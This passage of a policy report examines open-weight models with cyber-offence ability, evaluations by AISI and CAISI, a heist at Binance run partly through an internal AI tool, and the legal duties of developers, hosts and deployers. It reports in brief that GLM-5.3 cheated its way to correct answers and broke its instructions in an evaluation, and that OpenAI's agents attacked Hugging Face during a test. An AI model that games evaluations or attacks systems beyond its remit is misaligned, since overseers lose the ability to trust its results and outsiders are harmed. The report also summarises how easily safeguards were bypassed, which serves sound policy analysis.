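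### Open weights on a host's servers

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, also hosts them and sells subscriptions from $18 a month. A host receives its customers' prompts and knows how they pay, so it can keep logs, run classifiers and close accounts much as OpenAI does. However, a banned customer can use the same model through another host.

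| | Closed model | Open-weight model at a host | Open-weight model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts? | The developer or a cloud host | The host | Only the user |
| Who can ban the user? | The developer or a cloud host | The host, but only from its own service | Nobody |
| Who can repair a safeguard? | The developer | The host, for its own customers | Only the user |
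| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer | The host, from its own service | Nobody |

Hosts matter because the best open-weight models are too large for most people's computers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory needed to run it at 217 gigabytes, many times what an ordinary laptop has. A criminal who wants to run it privately would probably have to buy or rent specialised processors. The company that rents them out can see who pays and how much computing they use, but it does not normally look at what its customers' programs do.

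Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 puts few demands on hosts. Anyone may modify the model and use it commercially, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review, and only if they plan to offer the model to outside customers as a service. That threshold covers the largest cloud companies but exempts small hosts, which may have less money for monitoring. Companies that undergo the review still need to monitor what their customers do afterwards.

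### How AISI measured the lag

AISI looks for a closed model that performs about as well as an open-weight one and compares their release dates. In its July study, it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out how a program works. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the eight hardest required a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at every level of difficulty.

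The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on short tasks | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
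| Result on the simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost per short task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of one full attempt on the network | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |

AISI concludes that the lag is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5, which would matter to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets and can accept many failures. The cost comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time. It uses the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so a user's real costs could differ.

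AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated network also had no defenders responding to the attack, so a real network could be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI, which tests models for the US government, independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows that models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits for known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, scored 57.2%. AISI therefore warned that its figures did not predict how long open-weight models would take to match the closed models released in April.

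### What GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

GLM-5.2 still refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent it that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In a separate test, CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad intent, and it refused none of them.

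A criminal can easily leave the bad intent out of a request, so these refusals would mostly stop careless users. They also show the model's safeguards at their strongest, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. CAISI describes the results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. AISI similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but did little to impede the testing.

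### The release of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai made the model entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The training included practice at finding software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

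In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Defenders and attackers share the work of finding flaws, so the model's strongest result was on the skill most useful for defence.

During the delay, selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai or another host runs. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

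Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders who could not get access to Mythos. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system, and it offered to scan open-source projects. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. Two weeks may be enough for partners to discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, but it gives the makers of affected software very little time to fix the flaws the model can find.

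OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly on August 17, warning that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic responded on September 29 by publishing its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

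Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. On this measure, a similar model became freely available less than five months after Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview.

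Both companies compete with Z.ai, and both sell restricted models that look more valuable if the alternatives seem dangerous. But other testers also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. The security company Irregular had found earlier that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some attacks with several stages, but that the model also broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

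The research group Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than Anthropic does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch's index of combined cyber test results to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The disagreement is a reason to treat any single estimate with caution, since a model can catch up sooner on one kind of task than on others.

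### Whether restrictions on closed models still matter

Some security specialists think open-weight models have made the restrictions pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should focus on protecting systems.

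Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, a group of malware analysts, received a copy of the working files he had left on a server. He was not very skilled and often gave vague instructions, but the AI models filled in the technical steps. Uren believes the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself.

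That may well be true, but the man used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Together they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, so he had little reason to try others. The case is good evidence that ordinary break-ins no longer require the most capable models. It is also evidence that the safeguards on those two models were weak, and developers might be able to improve them.

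Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by a single difficult task, so criminals could benefit from private AI agents that help with many tasks. A model does not need to rival Mythos to write phishing emails, sort stolen files and manage routine steps of a break-in, so restricting the best models would do little to prevent these uses.

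The case for restrictions rests on the hardest tasks, where closed models still outperform open-weight ones. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 flaws. GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap within weeks, but Astra, a closed model that did much better on the same test, became available six days after GLM-5.3's weights did. OpenAI's limits on advanced security work with Astra therefore still withhold help that no open-weight model can match.

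A delay of a few months also gives defenders time to repair flaws. How much it helps depends on how quickly they do so. Suppose an organisation patches half of its remaining known flaws every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still unpatched is

R = (1/2)^(t/h)

| Time to patch half the remaining flaws | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
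| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A fast organisation is largely protected after four months, while a slow one is still exposed after seven. The three extra months help the organisation in the middle row most. The formula covers only flaws that the organisation knows about, so defenders also need a model that can find unknown flaws, and they need it before criminals have one.

That head start exists only if the developer keeps the new abilities from the public while defenders use them. AISI counted its four to seven months from the release of models such as Opus 4.6, which criminals could also use except where its safeguards blocked them. Mythos Preview is a better example of a head start because trusted defenders had it for more than four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and they used that time to find a great many flaws.

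The two views are therefore compatible, because each applies to a different kind of request. Blocking a closed model from attacking well-protected software denies a determined criminal a great deal for at least several months, while blocking it from writing a simple phishing page or exploiting an old flaw now makes little difference. The boundary between these kinds of request moves with each major open-weight release, so a developer would have to review it each time.

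### What criminals are seen using

If criminals already do their serious work with open-weight models, restrictions on closed ones achieve less than the argument about delay suggests. Nobody has published a reliable count of how often they do. Most cases that outsiders have documented in detail, such as the attack on the Mexican government and the Aurora ransomware operation, involved commercial products. But most of those attacks took place before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so they are weak evidence of what criminals prefer now.

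Developers' reports can't show what proportion of criminal groups use open-weight models, because the use of a private copy never appears in developers' logs. Suppose 60 criminal groups use closed models and 40 use open-weight ones. If developers catch a fifth of the groups on their services, they will report 12 cases involving closed models and none involving private copies. If security researchers find 10% of all the groups by looking at victims' networks and criminals' servers, they will find about six that use closed models and four that use open-weight ones. The researchers' sample is smaller but gives a much better idea of the proportions.

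Criminals have noticed open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help with hacking. An analyst at the security company Halcyon said criminals could use it to build their own versions of the malicious AI tools they now buy from one another. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security was more sceptical, telling Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers find isn't very good and that few criminals yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they would like.

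By October 6, more than five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out and thinks it weakens the case for banning open-weight models. If the model had caused a sudden wave of major attacks, someone would probably have seen signs of it. But investigators often discover a break-in months later, and may have no way to tell which model the attackers used.

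The lack of attacks also weakens the claim that restrictions on closed models are pointless. If criminals can get GLM-5.3 for free and are not yet doing much with it, something other than access is holding them back, such as limited skill or hardware. A closed service that supplies the hardware and an easy-to-use agent may still be worth protecting against misuse.

Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Such a finding doesn't by itself establish whether the attackers used an open-weight or a closed model, because an open-source agent program can still send its requests to a closed model.

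Better evidence could come from several places:

- Incident responders and police could record which models appear in seized computers and abandoned servers, with dates, so that others could compare the months before and after each major open-weight release.
- Researchers could follow what criminals do after a closed model refuses or bans them, and whether their later attacks succeed as often.
- Software makers could publish how many of the flaws found with restricted models had patches, and how many customers had installed them, by the time an open-weight model could find the same flaws.

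Uren's argument would be stronger if most groups in the first set of records had moved to open-weight models and carried out equally damaging attacks. Restrictions would look more useful if most had kept stealing keys to closed models despite the free alternatives. The figures on patches would show whether defenders use the delay.

### Who can still act

The developer has the most influence before it releases the weights. It can test what the model can do, ask outsiders to test it, and delay or cancel the release. It can also offer the model only through its own service at first and watch how people misuse it while it can still decide to withhold the weights. Z.ai's two weeks were short, but its decision shows that a company committed to open weights can still postpone a release on safety grounds.

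Developers could also try to build safeguards that resist removal. According to AISI, no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could reduce the risk. A useful test of this resistance would measure how much time, money and expertise someone needs to remove a safeguard, and how well the model works afterwards. Tests that only send prompts to an unmodified model don't measure resistance to removal.

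A more durable option is to leave a dangerous ability out of the model, because removing safeguards cannot expose an ability the model lacks. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and could have done less of that training. This would have deprived defenders of a good scanner, and might not have kept the ability scarce for long. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by further training a model whose weights were already public, and another company with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could do something similar.

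After a model's release, hosting firms can screen prompts, look for patterns across an account and cancel service to criminals. CAISI notes that a hosted copy may behave differently from the one it tested on its own servers. Competition weakens these controls, because criminals will choose a host that advertises that it does not monitor its customers over one that does. Sites that distribute weights can remove a model, but only from their own pages.

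Defenders can use the same models. A software maker can run GLM-5.3 on its own code and fix the flaws it finds, ideally before an attacker finds them. The attacker has an advantage because one missed flaw may be enough to get in, while the maker has to fix every serious flaw and persuade customers to install the patches. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to get basic security right and to use AI in their defence.

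Many basic precautions work whichever model a criminal uses. In the invented phishing case, the importer would have saved $48,000 by phoning the supplier before changing the bank details, whether the email came from ChatGPT, a private copy of GLM-5.3 or a person.

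## Who is obliged to act: contracts, laws and the arguments over responsibility

In the phishing example, no law required the importer to phone its supplier, and few laws require an AI developer to look for the people who wrote the email. OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts, warn victims and publish threat reports mostly by choice. These practices become duties if a company promises them in a contract, a legislature requires them, or a court decides that any careful company would have adopted them.

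### What usage policies demand

A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract that lists what customers may not do. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid fraud and breaking into computer systems. Users who violate the policy can lose their accounts. The developer could also sue them for breach of contract, but a lawsuit is rarely worth the legal fees when the criminal signed up with a false name and a stolen card.

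Businesses that build products on a model have to follow the developer's policy and also answer for what their users do. Suppose a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website and a visitor gets it to write fake invoices. The visitor may never have seen the policy, but the agency agreed to it, and the developer can end the agency's access to the model. The agency therefore needs its own rules and a way to notice abuse. The contracts leave many of the details to the agency, so a small business may do very little until the developer complains.

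Nearly all the contractual duties fall on the customer. The developer reserves the right to monitor and suspend accounts but does not usually promise outsiders that it will. A fraud victim is not a party to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. Licences for open-weight models, such as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, can impose even fewer duties.

Public promises can also bind a developer. US consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a regulator could sue a developer that advertised constant monitoring and did none, even if the developer otherwise had no duty to monitor. The risk of such a suit also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

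### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of the exchange's own AI tools against it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the preparation began in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through two fake interviews and downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.

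On October 20 the hackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of the wallet engineer and another colleague. One machine held a token that let anyone who had it install new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used the token to start the theft, and five wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

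Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and said that "none of it required a model."

The developer of the model behind the tool, whichever company it was, could probably have done little. The requests would have come from a real employee's computer through an approved tool, and the developer would have had trouble telling them from routine engineering. Binance decided which machines the tool could reach and was much better placed to ask why one engineer's session was accessing colleagues' computers. It has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it found the old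 ones inadequate.

The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, discusses what the law may expect of a company that is attacked through its AI agent. South Korea's privacy law requires companies to protect personal data and to supervise contractors who process it, even if they bought the AI from a famous supplier. A break-in does not automatically make the company liable. That would depend on whether its precautions matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse. 이 recommends separating permission to read data from permission to change it, and permission to draft messages from permission to send them. 이 also recommends logging what the AI does and having a way to disconnect it immediately. These measures would also be a sensible way to judge whether a company took enough care in a case where money was stolen.

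The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* promised to cover all losses from an emergency fund and the company's own money. This settled who would pay the customers, but not who was at fault. Binance had reacted to the first intrusion, and experienced hackers had deceived its staff. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting their work. Still, a company that gives an AI tool access to its employees' machines has to plan for the possibility that an employee is an impostor.

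### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates the developers of general-purpose models directly. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the Union, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork, but not from these duties if their model has systemic risk.

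The Act does not expressly order developers to search users' prompts for crime. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code lists "cyber offence" among the systemic risks that every signatory must examine, and requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model after its release. It suggests filtering prompts and outputs as one safeguard, and watching public forums and known malware as one way to learn how people use the model, but signatories choose the methods that suit their model.

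The code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. It may never learn this if the evidence is on a victim's network.

These rules focus on large disasters. The code defines cyber offence in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so a developer could comply fully while paying little attention to romance scams. The theft of $48,000 from a furniture importer would probably not be a reportable incident either.

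### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law lets these developers decide whether to promise to monitor accounts for attempted cyberattacks, but if one makes that promise in its framework and breaks it, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

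Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A crime generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion with no meaningful human oversight.

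The Binance theft was more than six times the financial threshold, but people directed it, so it would probably not qualify even if a covered model had powered the exchange's tool. The extortion of companies by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates would probably meet neither the threshold nor the autonomy requirement. By counting only autonomous crimes, the law excludes most of what criminals have done with AI so far, though that limit made sense when the main worry was a model acting alone.

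New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| Rule | Monitoring for criminal use | Incident reports | Published plans |
|---|---|---|---|
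| EU AI Act | Not expressly; developers must reduce systemic risks | Yes, without undue delay | No; developers give their documentation to the authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Partly, for large-scale cyberattacks, by methods the developer chooses | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes |
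| RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |

A US statute requires online providers to report child sexual abuse images that they know about, but does not require them to search for any. One reason for legislators to separate these duties is the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. A court could treat a company that searches under government orders as the government's agent, and might then exclude the evidence it found. A law that forced AI developers to scan every prompt for fraud could therefore help some criminals avoid conviction.

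### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

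- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

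All three focus more on the model than on its customers. Approval before release could reduce criminal misuse if the regulator tested whether safeguards hold, but a model can pass such a test and still attract thousands of scammers who use it only for ordinary tasks such as translation. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act suits cases where an agent attacks a stranger without being asked to, but it fits fraud much less well because a person intends the fraud.

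### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The American government has already used a strong power over a model's safeguards without a new statute. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "is informed" letter. Officials use such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules do not yet restrict. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world. The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

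The order applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the order. Anthropic understood the reason to be the reported way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust. If the official is right, the order was partly a judgment on Anthropic's conduct, which outsiders cannot assess without knowing what each side told the other.

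The government loosened the restriction in late June, while deciding which companies could use the models. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described this level of influence over AI as new. The government ended the licence requirement in a letter of June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that a licence was "no longer required" for exports, re-exports or deemed exports of either model.

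The order did not oblige Anthropic to monitor anyone or report any crime. It also restricted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is a criminal. Under the order, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in France could not. But it did lead a developer to withdraw a model and build a new classifier within three weeks. Anthropic did not dispute that governments need such a power. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it wanted the government to have "the ability to block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process" that was transparent and based on technical facts. The AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power and has a published procedure for using it.

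### Negligence and another person's crime

A victim can sue under existing law. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Each of these is difficult to show when the loss resulted from someone else's crime.

American courts do not normally require people to protect strangers from crime. They make exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or has increased the danger. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew about earlier attacks, had reduced security, and was the only one who could protect the shared parts of the building. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court decided that therapists must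 take reasonable care to protect a person their patient seriously threatens.

Lawyers for fraud victims could argue that a developer resembles that landlord because it controls a space where it knows crimes occur. Developers would find it hard to call phishing unforeseeable when their own threat reports describe it. But foreseeability alone does not create a duty, and foreseeing that some customers will commit fraud is much less specific than knowing that one customer is about to rob a particular importer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about aiding terrorism rather than negligence, the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable merely for knowing that terrorists used their services and failing to stop them.

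To decide whether a defendant took enough care, some courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Take the earlier example of a million accounts, in which an automated flag picks out about 5,090, including 90 criminals. At 15 minutes each and $60 an hour, a person could review them for about $76,000. If each criminal would otherwise steal $48,000 and each ban prevented the theft, the review would save $4.3 million, and omitting it would be careless. If criminals simply moved to another model and only one ban in 100 prevented a theft, it would save about $43,000 and would not be worth its cost. The break-even point is about one in 57. A developer's legal duty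 could therefore depend partly on how easily criminals can find a substitute, including an open-weight one.

Causation raises the same issue. A developer would argue that the fraudsters could have written their email without its model, and the importer would need the prompts, which may no longer be stored, to show otherwise. American courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage, and most online fraud causes only financial loss.

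From December 9, 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product and hold its maker liable for defects, even without proof of carelessness. That liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It would not compensate the company in this case for the money it sent to the wrong account.

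Liability also affects whether developers want to know about crimes. A developer that reads a customer's criminal plans and does nothing is in a worse position in court than one that deleted them unread, which gives developers a reason not to look. Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what a careful developer would have discovered, or legislators can protect companies that monitor and report in good faith. Too much protection would leave victims without a remedy when the monitoring was careless.

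### What the states accuse OpenAI of

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

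These suits are only partly about criminal misuse. The allegations about violence concern crimes that a user might commit against others, but most of the harms were to the users themselves. A state suing over what a company told its customers also avoids the hardest question in negligence, which is whether the company owed a duty of care to strangers. A ruling against OpenAI could make developers describe their safeguards more carefully without establishing that they must watch for fraudsters.

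California's suit of November 16 concerns an attack that OpenAI's own agents carried out on Hugging Face in July, during an evaluation, with no criminal customer involved. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state therefore does not have to explain why OpenAI should answer for somebody else's decision. If it wins, lawyers will cite the case for the care a developer owes when it runs its own agents, but it will be a weak precedent for cases where a customer uses a model for extortion.

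### Who should carry the duty

Because so little is settled in law, people argue from general principles about who ought to act. Four principles come up repeatedly, and they lead to different answers.

| Party | What it sees | What it can do cheaply | How it profits | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Prompts on their own services | Block dangerous requests | Sells access to the model | Regulators, courts and shareholders |
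| Hosts | Their customers' accounts and any prompts they keep | Close accounts, including those using open-weight models | Rents out computing and models | Regulators, courts and shareholders |
| Deployers | Their own users, staff and systems | Limit what an AI tool can reach | Saves labour or sells a product | Their customers, regulators and courts |
| Researchers | Victims' networks and criminals' servers | Warn victims and developers | Security firms sell protection; academics earn little | Clients, employers or universities |
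| Governments | Victims' reports and records they can demand | Pass on warnings and coordinate responses | Not directly | Voters, legislatures and courts |

The most intuitive reason to oblige someone to act is that they know about the misuse. A developer whose records contain stolen passenger data has information that the airline urgently needs. The same reasoning applies to a host when the developer gets no prompts, to a deployer like Binance when the misuse looks suspicious only from inside the company, and to a researcher who finds an attacker's files. A government that has connected several victims' complaints should likewise warn the next target. But a duty based on knowledge rewards those who avoid acquiring it. A developer could offer more customers zero data retention or release its weights, and a researcher could decline to open an exposed server. Basing the duty on what a company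 *could* see would remove that way out, but it would also press the company to read more innocent people's conversations. Neither version of the duty covers misuse of a private copy of an open-weight model.

Economists often prefer to place the duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, an approach the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Who that is depends on the crime. If the importer confirms 20 changes of bank details a year by phone, at $10 a call, it spends $200 to avoid a possible loss of $48,000, which is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a fraud is above about 0.4%. For a new exploit against well-protected software, the model's developer can refuse one request for less than thousands of companies would spend repairing their systems. Hosts are best placed to stop repeated abuse of an open-weight model on their own servers,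 and a deployer can narrow its tool's permissions before anyone attacks. Researchers can easily pass on a server address, and a government agency can send one warning to an entire industry.

Taken literally, this approach can blame the victim. A pensioner could have avoided a romance scam by ignoring the first message, which costs nothing, but few people would excuse the scammer's suppliers for that reason. The law can separate the duty to take a precaution from the duty to pay when it fails. Banking rules in some countries do this by making banks refund victims of certain frauds. Estimating the costs is also difficult, because developers hold most of the data and have an interest in the result.

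On a third view, those who earn money from a model should pay for the crimes it assists, as employers pay for accidents in their factories. This covers developers and hosts, and deployers to the extent that the model makes them money. It would spare most academics and governments, though security firms that sell protection against AI-assisted crime also gain from it. A levy on the companies could compensate victims, who would not need to prove which model wrote an email.

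However, profit is a poor measure of responsibility. A company that sells an expensive, closely monitored model would pay more than a company that gives away the weights of a dangerous model. Legitimate customers would pay much of the levy through higher prices. Unless the levy fell when a developer improved its safeguards, it would raise money without giving developers a reason to prevent crime.

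The last argument is about legitimacy. Decisions about whose conversations to read, whom to exclude from a widely used service and when to call the police affect people's freedom, but citizens do not elect OpenAI's safety team and cannot vote it out. Its referrals to the police remain largely voluntary. On this view, governments should write the rules, courts should hear complaints, and developers, hosts and deployers should apply criteria that a legislature has approved. Researchers could not punish anyone, but their evidence could help the public judge how well the others did.

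The June order is the best evidence against handing the whole task to governments. An elected administration acted on reasons it did not fully publish, and defenders lost access along with everyone else. Governments also run their own hacking operations, so they have uses for customers' prompts other than protecting victims. And they are too slow to stop the fastest attacks, which only a developer, a host or the company under attack can stop in time.
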